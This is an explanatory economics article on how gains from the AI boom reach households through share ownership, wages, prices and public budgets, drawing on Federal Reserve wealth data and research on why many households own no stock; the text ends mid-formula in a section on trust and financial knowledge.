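# Household Balance Sheets and Who Captures the Returns from AI-Driven Growth

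## What a household balance sheet is and how AI profits reach it

A household balance sheet lists what a household owns and owes on a given date. Economists use it to work out who gains when the price of something people own goes up, for example when the value of an AI company rises by a trillion dollars. The boom in artificial intelligence has made the sums involved very large.

On 23 November 2026, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips run much of the AI industry, rose 31.48% after its board reinstated Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive who had resigned eleven days earlier. Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value, the largest one-day increase on record according to *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The company's chips were the same as on the previous Friday, but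 investors had become more optimistic about its future. The gain went to whoever held the shares that morning, in proportion to their holdings.

### Two households

Assets are the things of value a household owns, such as money in the bank, a car, a house, pension savings, and shares. Debts are what it owes. Net worth, or wealth, is assets minus debts at one moment, and it can be negative.

The first of two hypothetical households is a thirty-year-old woman who rents her flat, works in hospital billing and takes home $50,000 a year. The second is a man who founded an AI company and still owns a tenth of it. The most recent outside investors bought in at a price that valued the whole company at $2 billion.

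| | Renter | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | $4,000 | $500,000 |
| Car | $9,000 | none |
| House | none | $3,000,000 |
| Retirement account, in a share fund | $20,000 | none |
| Shares in his own company | none | $200,000,000 |
| Debts | $9,000 | $1,500,000 |
| **Net worth** | **$24,000** | **$202,000,000** |

Nearly all of the founder's wealth is equity. Equity (also called shares or stock) is an ownership claim on a company's profits and value. Someone who owns a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of whatever the company pays out to shareholders, and a tenth of the price if the company is sold. Shareholders are paid last, after suppliers, staff, lenders and the tax authorities, so the value of their claim swings much more than the company's sales do.

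His company is private, meaning its shares do not trade on a stock exchange and mostly only insiders and qualified investors can buy them. The $200 million is therefore an estimate, taken from the last deal. Nvidia is public, so anyone can buy its shares on an exchange, and their price changes throughout the trading day.

The renter owns shares too, though she has probably never chosen an individual stock. Her retirement account holds an index fund, which buys stock in every company on a published list, in this case the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Economists call this indirect holding, while direct holding means owning shares in your own name.

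Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists only two outside holders with more than 5% of the stock, the fund managers BlackRock (7.43%, as of the end of 2023) and Vanguard (7.31%). These firms can sell the shares and vote many of them, but the gains belong to their clients, who include people like the renter as well as some very rich people and large institutions. The report lists Huang with 3.58%, which includes shares held by a family foundation from which he cannot profit. Without those shares, he and his family's trusts hold about 3.3%.

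A trillion-dollar rise is worth about $33 billion to the Huang family and about $73 billion to Vanguard's clients combined. The renter's share is harder to see. The S&P 500 rose 4.73% that Monday, which would have added about $950 to her $20,000.

### Following one dollar of profit

A share price is investors' estimate of future profits. The profits themselves reach owners by several routes, which can be traced in Nvidia's accounts. In August Nvidia (2026) reported sales of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July, including $89.0 billion from data centres. Nvidia spent 25 cents of each dollar of sales on making and supplying its products and 9 cents on running costs, mostly research. These costs include employees' pay, which is deducted before profit is calculated.

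Nvidia's profit before tax was $71.5 billion. That includes $7.8 billion in gains on its stakes in other companies, so it overstates what Nvidia earned from chips. Each dollar of the profit divides roughly as follows.

About 17 cents was income tax.

About 8 cents was dividends, cash that a company pays on each share. At 25 cents a share for the quarter, a saver whose fund holds ten Nvidia shares for her is due $2.50, and the Huang family is due about $203 million. A company's directors set its dividend and can change it sharply. Nvidia (2026) had announced the increase from 1 cent a share only one quarter before.

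About 28 cents went on buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. Shareholders who sell get cash, and the rest own a slightly larger percentage of the company because fewer shares remain. Nvidia's average share count fell by 0.7% over the year, less than buybacks alone would have reduced it, because the company also gives employees new shares as part of their pay.

The remaining 47 cents stayed in the company. Nvidia put $15.8 billion into shares of other companies that quarter and $5.8 billion into inventories, and its customers' unpaid bills grew by $22.3 billion. Owners benefit from retained profit only through the value of their shares, which rises by at least the amount kept if investors expect the company to earn a good return on it, and by less if they expect the company to waste it.

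This division is an accounting one, and the cash moved differently. Nvidia's operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash in the quarter, slightly less than it paid out to shareholders, and it borrowed $24.9 billion. Still, the share of profit returned to shareholders seems fairly steady. In the next quarter Nvidia earned $65.3 billion after tax and returned $28.1 billion of it, or 43%, almost exactly the same share as the quarter before.

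The rise of 23 November, nearly a trillion dollars, was about fifteen times the company's after-tax profit in its latest quarter. A share price is in principle today's value of everything investors expect the company to pay out over many years, so a modest change in expectations can change shareholders' wealth more in an afternoon than dividends do in a decade. Of these routes, only the share price is open to the owners of a young company that makes no profit, like the founder's.

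### Income, wealth and gains that nobody has sold

Income is a flow, measured per month or per year, while wealth is a stock, measured on a particular day. Labour income comes from work, and capital income, such as dividends, comes from owning assets.

Income and net worth can give very different pictures of the same person. Suppose the founder pays himself $150,000 a year, and a new investor then buys in at twice the old share price. His net worth rises by $200 million, but his salary stays the same, so a survey of incomes would still put him alongside a well-paid engineer.

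His $200 million is an unrealised gain, a rise in the value of an asset that its owner has not sold. If he sells a tenth of his shares, he realises a tenth of the gain, and US income tax generally applies only then. Unrealised gains still matter, although economists sometimes dismiss them as paper wealth. A rich owner can borrow against shares without selling any, and people spend slightly more when their portfolios grow. Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, a newsletter from the news site Axios, cite Federal Reserve research that puts the increase at about a penny of spending for each dollar gained.

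Unrealised gains can also disappear. The Fortune article *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) described Nvidia's record day as reversing much of the loss that followed Huang's departure. Shareholders who sold in the slump made that loss permanent. For those who held on, the trillion-dollar gain was mostly a recovery that left them not far from where they began the fortnight.

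The same distinction appears in the official statistics. *Recent Developments* (2026), a quarterly summary from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, attributes changes in household wealth mainly to transactions, when people buy or sell assets or take on or pay down debt, and to revaluations, when the price of something they already own changes. The renter builds wealth almost entirely through transactions. If she saves $200 a month, she adds $2,400 in a year. The founder got his $200 million through revaluation and could not have saved nearly that much from his salary.

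### Wages, prices and public budgets

AI reaches households through ownership, wages, the prices of what people buy, and public budgets. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up with a gain or a loss once all four channels are counted, which can differ a good deal from who first received the money.

AI is pushing pay in different directions for people who live on their wages. Navin Girishankar's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points to strong demand for the electricians and construction managers who build data centres, and to salaries in the high six and even seven figures for top AI researchers. Between these groups are roughly 20 million Americans in office, administrative and business jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that today's technology could automate between 35%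 and 46% of their tasks. How many of them will lose work as a result is uncertain, and a job that loses a third of its tasks may well survive. The renter's job in hospital billing is in this group.

Prices can fall if AI lets companies produce something with fewer hours of work and competition forces them to pass on the saving. Prices can also rise, because data centres use a great deal of electricity. In Virginia, which has many of them, CSIS attributes an $11 increase in the average monthly household electricity bill ($132 a year) to their growth, even after regulators created a separate class of rates to protect households. Tenants who own no shares pay the increase too.

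Public budgets gain from taxes on profits, such as the $11.8 billion that Nvidia booked in its July quarter, and from local taxes on data centres, which CSIS considers modest. They lose if workers who paid income tax become unemployed and claim benefits. Legislators decide whether any of the money comes back to the renter as a service or a lower tax bill, which makes this the hardest channel to predict.

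She gained $950 once from a very good day on the stock market, but a 5% raise or pay cut would change her income by $2,500 every year.

### Future wages as an asset

That comparison suggests something is missing from her balance sheet. She owns one more thing of great value, which is her ability to earn for the next 35 years. Economists call it human capital, and they value it as they would a share or a bond, by adding up the future payments and counting distant ones for less. If *W* is yearly pay, *T* the number of working years left and *r* the yearly rate at which a future dollar loses value compared with one in hand, the total is

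$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{W}{(1+r)^t}$$

If she takes home $50,000 a year for 35 years, her future wages are worth about $1.07 million today at a discount rate of 3%, or about $725,000 at 6%. The choice of rate is a judgement, and a higher rate makes sense for someone whose pay is less certain. Both values are at least thirty times the $24,000 net worth in the table.

No balance sheet includes future pay. The Federal Reserve's version lists housing, deposits, shares, businesses and pension entitlements. Leaving out future pay is reasonable because people can't sell their future wages, lenders will advance only a little against them, and they have no market price. But the omission distorts comparisons. A retired woman with the same $24,000 as the renter has the same net worth, yet she is far poorer because she has no working years ahead of her.

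AI can raise or lower the value of this hidden asset by changing someone's prospects at work. Suppose AI lowers the renter's pay by 10% for the rest of her career. She would lose between $72,000 and $107,000 in today's money, which is at least three times her net worth, and her retirement account would have to more than quadruple to make up for it. If AI instead made her more productive and raised her pay by 10%, she would gain the same amount. Neither change would appear in wealth statistics.

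She cannot spread the risk either, because a worker generally has one occupation, while an investor can hold shares in five hundred companies. Girishankar argues that a long spell out of work becomes "a balance-sheet problem" as well as an income problem, because families run down savings, draw on retirement accounts and put off buying a home. If the renter lost her job, she would lose both her wages and the assets those wages would have bought. Girishankar describes what could happen and gives no estimate, but the mechanism needs no special assumptions about AI.

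### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, the net worth of US households rose by $12.8 trillion to $195.9 trillion (the figures include non-profit organisations, a small part of the total). Peck and Phillips call it the largest quarterly increase on record in dollars. Growth and inflation make dollar records common, but wealth also reached a record 8.28 times households' yearly disposable income. Stocks accounted for $10.7 trillion of the increase and real estate for $1.1 trillion. The Federal Reserve attributes the rise to share prices without mentioning AI, but Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI whom Peck and Phillips quote, credits the AI boom and the profits that investors expect from it. Stocks also made up a larger share of household wealth than in earlier booms. They were 33% of it at the end of 2025, compared with about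 27% in early 2000, at the height of the internet bubble, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. Meanwhile, many lower-income Americans, who owned few stocks or none, faced falling real wages and stubborn inflation. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% held 51% of stocks and mutual fund shares, and the poorer half of the country held less than 1%.

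## Who owns what across the wealth distribution

Those last two figures, 51% of stocks for the richest 1% and less than 1% for the poorer half, come from the Distributional Financial Accounts, in which the Federal Reserve (the Fed) estimates every quarter how the country's wealth is divided among households. The Fed bases its estimates on a survey and national totals because no American agency keeps a register of what each household owns.

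### A survey and a set of totals

Every three years since 1989, interviewers for the Survey of Consumer Finances have asked a sample of families what they own, owe and earn. The Federal Reserve published the 2025 results in October 2026 in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*. They are based on 4,367 interviews, according to *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), an article on Bureaucracy Times, a small blog about federal agencies. A purely random sample of that size would contain about four families from the top 0.1%, so the Fed adds families whose tax records suggest they are rich and gives each of them less weight in the results. It deliberately leaves out people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans.

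The quarterly accounts fill in the years between surveys. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes three steps. Staff first adjust the survey's categories to match those of the Financial Accounts, the national balance sheet that gives a total for each kind of asset and debt. They then estimate what each group held in quarters without a survey, interpolating between surveys and forecasting after the most recent one. Finally, they calculate each group's percentage of each asset and multiply it by the national total. If the top 0.1% hold a quarter of all stock in the adjusted survey, and households own $64 trillion of stock, that group's holdings in the accounts are $16 trillion.

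Those are roughly the actual numbers. The table ranks households by net worth. Its figures are from the second quarter of 2026, except those for retirement accounts, which are from the first quarter.

| Wealth group | Households | Average net worth | Share of net worth | Share of stocks and mutual funds | Share of retirement accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 137,000 | $204 million | 15% | 25% | 1.2% |
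| Next 0.9% | 1.2 million | $26 million | 17.5% | 26% | 10.6% |
| Next 9% | 12 million | $5.5 million | 36.4% | about 38% | 48.7%, together with the bottom 50% |
| Next 40% | 55 million | $980,000 | 28.8% | about 10% | 39.5% |
| Bottom 50% | 68 million | $63,000 | 2.3% | about 1% | see next 9% |

The net worth shares come from the accounts, as reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The stock shares of the top two groups are calculated from dollar amounts in Fortune's analysis of the same data, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The 38% is an estimate that assumes the next 9% still hold 74 cents of stock for every dollar held by the top 1%, as they did in the third quarter of 2025. The retirement shares come from FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

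Housing and debt are spread much more widely than stock. In recent years the next 40% have held more of the country's housing than any other group, and the bottom half have owed roughly three-tenths of household debt. The top 1% hold around half of the value of unincorporated businesses.

### Is the bottom half's share of stock 1.1% or 0.6%?

Reports differ on the share of stock held by the bottom half of the wealth distribution. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* put it at 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, almost unchanged for a year. Axios reported less than 1% for the second quarter. The headline of an October article by Duprey (2026), *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock Than the Bottom Half*, implies about 0.6% if the top 1% hold 51%.

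A real fall in the bottom half's share of stocks from 1.1% to 0.6% in three months is hard to believe. The Fed assumes that every wealth group holds the same mix of stocks, so a rally raises the value of every group's holdings in the same proportion. For the fall to be real, the bottom half would have had to sell nearly half their shares in one quarter. A revision to the estimates or a different way of counting seems more likely. A 1.1% share is about $10,400 of stock per household and a 0.6% share is about $5,500, averaged over the bottom half's 68 million households, many of which own none. The average in the top 1% is $24 million.

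A bigger problem is that the 51% and 1% figures exclude shares held in workplace retirement plans, such as the 401(k) that many American employers offer. The Fed counts the balance of such a plan as a pension entitlement, even if all the money is in a share fund. If the renter's $20,000 is in one of these plans, none of it appears in the stock column.

The top 1% have about $1.9 trillion in these accounts, which is 11.8% of the total, so the total is about $16 trillion. If 60% of that is in shares, a rough correction would lower the top 1%'s share of all household stock from 51% to about 46% and raise the next 40%'s share from 10% to about 14%. Ownership would still be very unequal, but the middle of the distribution would have a noticeably larger stake than the usual headline figures show.

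Defined-benefit pensions, which promise a fixed monthly payment, are spread even more evenly. The top 1% hold only 6.6% of them (1.6% for the top 0.1% and 5.0% for the next 0.9%). But pension members gain little from a stock boom, because the employer, or the taxpayer for a public school or police force, keeps any surplus in the fund and usually has to cover any shortfall.

### How portfolios change with wealth

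The poorest quarter of families had a median net worth of $1,700 in 2025, down from $3,800 in 2022 after adjusting for inflation. The group's average was below zero because some families owe more than they own. A family at the median might have a used car, a small bank balance and a loan. Renters had a median net worth of $10,600, so the renter in the earlier example, with $24,000, has more wealth than most renters.

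Debt is hardest on such families. The share of all families who had fallen behind on a loan payment in the previous year rose from 12.2% to 19.6% between the two surveys, and the share two months or more late rose from 4.9% to 8.2%. Debt payments took more than 40% of income for 8.6% of families. Student debt has also shifted towards people who earn less, with the top fifth of families by income now owing 25% of the total, down from 30% in 2001.

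Higher up within the bottom half, the main asset is a house with a mortgage. The mortgage magnifies the effect of price changes on the owner's equity. A family with a $200,000 house and a $180,000 loan has $20,000 in equity, which a 10% fall in house prices would wipe out. Something like this happened across the country after 2007. Beren reports that the bottom half's share of net worth reached 4.1% in 1992, fell to under 1% after the housing crash and has recovered only to 2.3%.

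For the next 40%, retirement accounts are the most important asset after the house. This group has 28.8% of net worth, 39.5% of the money in retirement accounts and only about a tenth of the stock held outside them. The pattern reverses for the top 0.1%, who hold just 1.2% of retirement money. US law caps what a person can pay into these accounts at some tens of thousands of dollars a year, which is trivial to a household worth $204 million.

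The two wealthiest groups own different assets. Osmonbekov's figures for the second quarter of 2026 work out as follows.

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth | $28 trillion | $32.5 trillion |
| Stocks and mutual funds | $16.2 trillion (58% of net worth) | $16.7 trillion (51%) |
| Real estate | $2 trillion (7%) | $4.7 trillion (14%) |
| Retirement accounts | $0.23 trillion (1%) | $1.7 trillion (5%) |

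Since the end of 2019 the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the next 0.9% has grown by 68%. The average household in the top 0.1% now has 7.7 times as much wealth as the average household in the next 0.9%, the highest ratio since the series began in 1989. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that this is largely due to the mix of assets each group holds, since stocks have risen faster than homes. He doubts that the split is permanent and sees it as the result of particular recent shocks. He also points out that the Fed does not follow the same households over time, so part of the top group's growth comes from new fortunes replacing faded ones.

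### What "corporate equities" includes

According to a notice on the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page, the corporate equities category covers both publicly traded and privately held corporations, although the phrase "stocks and mutual funds" makes most readers think of the stock exchange. The Fed's label for a separate category, "Private businesses", had encouraged that misreading, and staff renamed it "Unincorporated businesses" in June 2026. The two categories differ by legal form. A partnership or a sole trader's shop falls under unincorporated business, and a corporation falls under equities even if three people own all of it.

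The founder in the earlier example would appear in the stock column with his $200 million, assuming his company is a corporation, as most start-ups with outside investors are. So would the owner of a large family-held manufacturer. The top 1%'s 51% therefore includes closely held companies that a saver with an index fund cannot buy, so it is not 51% of the stock market. The published category does not show how much of the 51% these companies make up.

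The accounts also cannot show whether the top 0.1% own more AI shares than the rest of the top 1%, Zwick notes, because the Fed assumes the same mix of stocks for every group. The top 0.1% probably do, if only because founders and early employees hold large stakes in single companies, but that is an inference from how start-ups work.

### Stock owners in the 2025 survey

The survey is better for counting owners because it records whether each family owns any stock. In 2025, 56% of families did, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. The other 44% owned none, for reasons ranging from having nothing to invest to distrust of finance.

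Only 19% of families owned shares directly in 2025. The Fed's figure excludes shares in managed accounts, funds and retirement accounts (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). The median direct holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, so a small number of very large portfolios must hold most of the value of directly held shares.

That median rose 83% from $16,400 in 2022, in 2025 dollars. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 43% from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, so prices alone do not seem to explain the increase. Beren suggests that many people with small holdings sold them all, which would raise the median among the remaining owners. Direct ownership rose six percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and the Fed regards part of that rise as temporary. At 19%, it is still well above its 2019 level of 15.2%.

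### Age

Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group in America. Their median net worth was $504,000 in 2025, up 37% in three years, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* (2026). The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), attributes the increase to steady stock market gains. For families headed by someone under 35, the median fell 23% to $33,000, which the Fed attributes to a reversal of earlier gains in the value of their businesses.

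Much of a gap like this is normal. People save during their working lives and spend the savings later, so the old tend to have more at any given time. The young also have more future wages, which surveys of wealth leave out. But the gap still gives the old and the young opposite stakes in AI. If profits rise at the expense of pay, a retired couple with a large portfolio gains, while a thirty-year-old with $33,000 and 35 years of work ahead probably loses.

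### Race and ethnicity

The gaps by race are also wide. The following medians are in 2025 dollars.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $238,700 | $311,900 | $332,100 |
| Black | $30,600 | $49,100 | $36,800 |
| Hispanic | $45,900 | $67,400 | $79,600 |
| Asian | not available | $586,600 | $677,600 |

DeSilver (2026) compiled these figures from the Fed's data in *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*, which the Pew Research Center published on 24 November. Pew withdrew the article within hours, retitled the page *How Household Wealth Varies by Race and Ethnicity in the U.S.* and gave no reason beyond "pending further review". The Black median does not depend on Pew, because Bureaucracy Times had already reported the same $36,800 and the same 25% fall from the Fed's tables, along with a White median nine times as high. The rest of the table deserves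 more caution until Pew explains the withdrawal.

The Black median rose by 60% between 2019 and 2022 and then fell by a quarter by 2025, but some of that swing may be sampling noise because the whole survey covers only a few thousand families. The 2025 median was still higher than in 2019, and just above the $35,500 of 2001. If the 2025 figure is right, the typical Black family has gained almost no wealth in nearly 25 years, whereas the 2022 median was 38% above the 2001 level.

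The most detailed figures on stock ownership by race are from the 2022 survey. beSpacific's *A booming US stock market doesn't benefit all racial and ethnic groups equally*, which reproduces an earlier Pew analysis, reports that 66% of White families owned some stock, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families. Among families that owned stock, the average holding was $568,100 for White families, $97,400 for Hispanic families and about $80,000 for Black families. Including families with no stock, White families owned roughly twelve times as much on average as Black families.

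In 2022, Hispanic families had a higher median net worth than Black families, but a smaller share of them owned stock, and their average stock holding, counting families that owned none, was slightly lower. Two groups with similar wealth can therefore have quite different exposure to a boom in share prices, depending on whether they hold that wealth in houses or retirement funds.

### Record concentration or "little changed"?

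In the Federal Reserve's accounts, the top 1% held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the largest share since the series began. But the Fed's report on its 2025 survey called wealth inequality little changed. These findings appear to conflict for several reasons.

One is timing, because interviewers asked their questions during 2025, while the record is from the middle of 2026, after the largest quarterly rise in wealth ever measured in dollars. FRED's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026) puts the share at 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025, 35.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.5% in the second. More than half of the year's increase came in that last quarter, which no survey has covered.

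The record is also partly a forecast. The Fed published the second-quarter accounts in September, before the 2025 survey came out, so it was still projecting from the 2022 survey. After the 2022 survey appeared in October 2023, staff took until mid-December to build it into the accounts. A similar delay this time would bring in the 2025 results in December 2026, and the Fed might then revise the record. If the survey really found little change, a downward revision seems more likely than an upward one, at least for 2025.

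The survey also misses the people who have gained most. Jensen Huang's family stake in Nvidia was worth well over $100 billion after the rise of 23 November, and the sample includes nobody that rich. The accounts divide up national totals that include such people's stock, so a boom that mainly enriched a few hundred founders could raise the top share in the accounts but barely change the survey's results.

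Finally, the distribution as a whole can be "little changed" while some groups do badly. Bureaucracy Times points out that the Fed's next key finding was that changes in wealth had largely reinforced existing gaps. It contrasts the 56% fall in the bottom quarter's median with a 31% rise, to $3.67 million, for the tenth of families with the highest usual income. (The Associated Press calls this group the richest tenth, but the ranking is by income.) A loss of $2,100 is severe for a family that had $3,800. Across a quarter of the country's households, though, it adds up to about $70 billion, or 0.04% of household wealth, which is too little to show up in any measure based on wealth shares.

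The overall median hardly moved, from $211,100 to $215,900. Bureaucracy Times combined the Fed's standard errors, which measure how far a result might be off because of who happened to be sampled, and got a standard error of about $10,400 for the change between the surveys. The reported gain of $4,800 is less than half of that, so it cannot be distinguished from zero.

Income inequality fell slightly in the survey. Average family income dropped from $155,300 to $145,200, mostly because incomes at the top fell. Each survey asks about income in the previous calendar year, so the 2022 round covered 2021, when Americans realised more capital gains than in any year since at least 1979. A decline from that peak was almost inevitable. Income inequality could fall while stock wealth rose because rich families who held on to rising shares in 2024 grew wealthier without reporting the gains as income.

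### Owners outside American households

Foreign investors, pension funds, universities and charities own a large part of American companies, and a table of household shares omits their holdings or includes them only indirectly.

The foreign-owned share of US corporate stock depends on the definition. In the Fed's national accounts, it has been a little under a fifth in recent years. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, estimated about 40% for 2019. Their figure is higher mainly because they also counted foreign parent companies' ownership of their American subsidiaries. They put retirement plans and accounts at roughly 30%, non-profit organisations at about 5% and the taxable accounts of American households at only about a quarter. The lower foreign figure is probably the better guide for listed AI companies, since subsidiaries wholly owned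 by a foreign parent are not publicly traded.

Who owns a company's shares also affects how the returns can be taxed. A US tax on the capital gains of American households does not apply to a Norwegian pension fund or a university endowment, so Congress would have to tax the company's profits to collect much from either.

### Europe and poorer countries

Wealth is somewhat less concentrated in Europe than in North America. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth held just under 60% of wealth in Europe and about 70% in North America. However, only around one in ten euro area households holds listed shares directly, roughly half the American rate.

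Pensions explain part of the difference. Germany, France and Italy rely mainly on state pensions paid for by today's workers, so those pensions have no large investment funds behind them. The Netherlands and Denmark do have large pension funds, and a Dutch nurse with no brokerage account may own shares in American technology companies through hers.

Most people in poorer countries have no income from capital. The economist Marco Ranaldi estimated that the share of people with any such income rose from 20% in 2000 to 32% in 2016, in a set of countries with about 60% of the world's population. Ranaldi and Branko Milanovic also compared 47 countries by how far capital income goes to the rich and labour income to everyone else. Countries with a sharper division tended to have more unequal incomes overall. The exception was the Nordic countries, where ownership is highly concentrated but incomes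 are among the most equal in the world.

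## Why many households own little or no stock

Economists find it hard to explain why 44% of American families own no stock. The standard theory of saving, which Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton worked out around 1970, implies that everyone with savings should hold at least some stock, however much they dislike risk. Economists call the gap between this prediction and what people do the participation puzzle.

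### The participation puzzle

Suppose a saver divides her money between a safe account and a fund that holds the whole stock market. Call the fraction in stocks *α*. She expects stocks to return *μ* a year, and the safe account pays *r*. The volatility *σ* is a measure of how far stock returns stray from their average in a typical year, and *γ* is her risk aversion, which is higher for more cautious people. In Merton's model she chooses the *α* that makes this as large as possible:

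$$\alpha(\mu-r)-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

She gains the extra return that she expects from stocks, minus a penalty for the risk. The best choice is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

For Swedish households, *Windfall gains and stock market participation* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2021) assumes that stocks beat the safe account by 4% a year with a volatility of 21%, and estimates risk aversion at about 3.2. With these inputs, the formula gives 0.04 / (3.2 × 0.21²), or about 0.28, so the saver should hold 28% of her savings in stocks.

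A small holding is attractive because the expected gain grows in proportion to *α*, while the risk penalty grows with its square. If she moves $500 of $10,000 into shares, she can expect an extra $20 a year, against a risk penalty of about $1.76. A 40% crash would cost her $200. Even a saver with a very high risk aversion of 20 should hold about 4.5% in stocks. In this model, only someone who expects stocks to do no better than the safe account should hold none.

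The formula ignores wages. People whose pay tends to fall with the stock market have a reason to hold fewer shares, but Briggs and colleagues found almost no correlation between pay and the stock market in Sweden. A worker whose job AI threatens might have a reason to hold more, because AI shares could rise as her pay fell.

### Costs, thin savings and expensive debt

With the inputs above, a person who owns no stock loses the equivalent of about 0.57% of savings a year, after allowing for risk, compared with holding the best share in stocks. That is $2,800 a year on the $500,000 that the founder in the earlier example keeps in the bank, but only $23 on the renter's $4,000. For a family with $1,700, the median net worth of the poorest quarter, it is about $10.

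Someone could reasonably decide that a gain of $10 a year is not worth opening an account and learning how it works. Annette Vissing-Jørgensen modeled this in 2003, with a one-time cost of entering the market and a further cost for each year of owning shares. The benefit of owning shares grows with savings while these costs stay fixed, so poorer people stay out and richer people invest, which is broadly the pattern in the data. Briggs and colleagues cite a Norwegian estimate of the yearly cost of $65 to $344, which would make stocks worthwhile only for people with savings above roughly $11,000 to $61,000. Many American brokers now charge no commission and sell fractions of a share, so what remains is mostly the time and effort involved.

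Many households also have little money they could safely invest in stock. In the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 63% of adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. Someone without that cushion may have to sell shares on short notice, whatever the price, and the simple formula leaves out this risk.

Credit card debt can fully explain why a household owns no stock. Paying off a card that charges 20% earns a certain 20% return. If stocks are expected to return 6%, the numerator of Merton's fraction is minus 14%, and the best stock holding is zero. An employer match can change this result. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar a worker saves, the immediate 50% return exceeds a year of card interest, provided she stays in the job long enough to keep the match.

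The reasons non-owners give only partly fit this account. The Philadelphia Fed's *Why Some Americans Don't Invest in the Stock Market* reports a January 2025 survey of 5,089 adults. About 57% personally owned no stock (the family figure is lower because one spouse's account counts for both). Of these non-owners, 45% said they had too little money, 39% that they did not understand the stock market, and 20% that it was too volatile. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 20% of non-owners chose only a lack of understanding.

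### What Swedish lottery winners did

If money is the main obstacle to owning stock, people who suddenly receive a lot of money should start buying shares. Briggs and colleagues could test this in Sweden, where the government recorded every resident's investments for some years, by matching those records to lottery players.

The researchers used three lotteries, whose prizes came to more than $500 million. In one, scratch-card winners went on television and drew a prize from a shuffled stack of tickets. Another was a monthly subscription lottery that raised money for the Social Democratic Party, and the third gave prizes to holders of certain savings accounts. Lottery players may differ from other people, and those who buy more tickets win more often. So the researchers compared only people with the same chance of winning, such as two subscribers with the same number of tickets in the same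 draw, because luck alone decides who gets the money within such a group.

Among households that owned no stock before the lottery draw, each $150,000 won raised the probability of owning some at the end of the year by 12 percentage points. The effect grew with the size of the prize and lasted for at least the next four years, although the later estimates are less precise. Among households that already owned stock, the probability hardly changed.

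| Prize | Rise in stock ownership among previous non-owners, compared with winners of under $1,500 |
|---|---|
| $1,500 to $15,000 | 1.4 points |
| $15,000 to $150,000 | 8.2 points |
| $150,000 to $300,000 | 17.7 points |
| Over $300,000 | 39.9 points |

So most of the non-owners who won more than $300,000 still did not buy any stock.

Briggs and colleagues then fitted a model with fixed costs to the same households' behaviour before they won. The model implied an entry cost of about $3,200 and predicted that a $150,000 win would raise ownership among non-owners by 31 percentage points, about three times the actual effect. Matching the winners' actual behaviour required an entry cost of about $31,000, or 70% of a year's income. Opening an account costs far less than that, so fixed costs can be only part of the explanation.

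Inertia does not seem to explain it either, because winners soon moved most of the money out of their bank accounts. Each $150,000 won made non-owners about 20 percentage points more likely to hold bonds. Less than 8% of the winnings went into property or paying off debt. Debt did matter for some households, since the effect on stock ownership was 21 percentage points for those without debt and 9 points for those with it.

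Pessimism about returns explains more. In a 2016 survey, lottery players expected Swedish shares to return 5.9% on average over the next year, below the historical average of 8.5%, and almost one in five expected a loss. Adding these beliefs to the model lowered the predicted effect from 31 points to about 20, which closed half of the gap. The researchers think pessimism's true contribution is larger, because they could not tell which respondents owned shares, and non-owners are probably more pessimistic than owners.

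People's beliefs may come partly from experience. A win had an effect of 14 points after a year when Swedish shares rose and 5 points after a year when they fell. The effect was also about twice as large for people who had seen good returns between the ages of 18 and 25. Both differences fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence for a link with experience is only suggestive.

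About two-thirds of the Swedish households already owned stock, so the rest may have been unusually reluctant to buy it. A windfall might draw in more people in a country where fewer own shares. The form of the prize also mattered, since the effect on stock ownership was close to zero for scratch-card winners who were paid in monthly instalments over 10 to 25 years. A follow-up paper, *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), found that a $100,000 windfall reduced the risky share of a household's portfolio by five percentage points. Households put much less of their windfalls into shares than the theory predicts.

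### Trust and financial knowledge

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales proposed a different obstacle in *Trusting the Stock Market* (2008). Their investor worries about being cheated, by a broker who disappears with the money or a company that invents its profits. If she thinks there is a probability *p* of losing everything, she buys shares only if

$$(1-p)(1+\mu)>1+r$$

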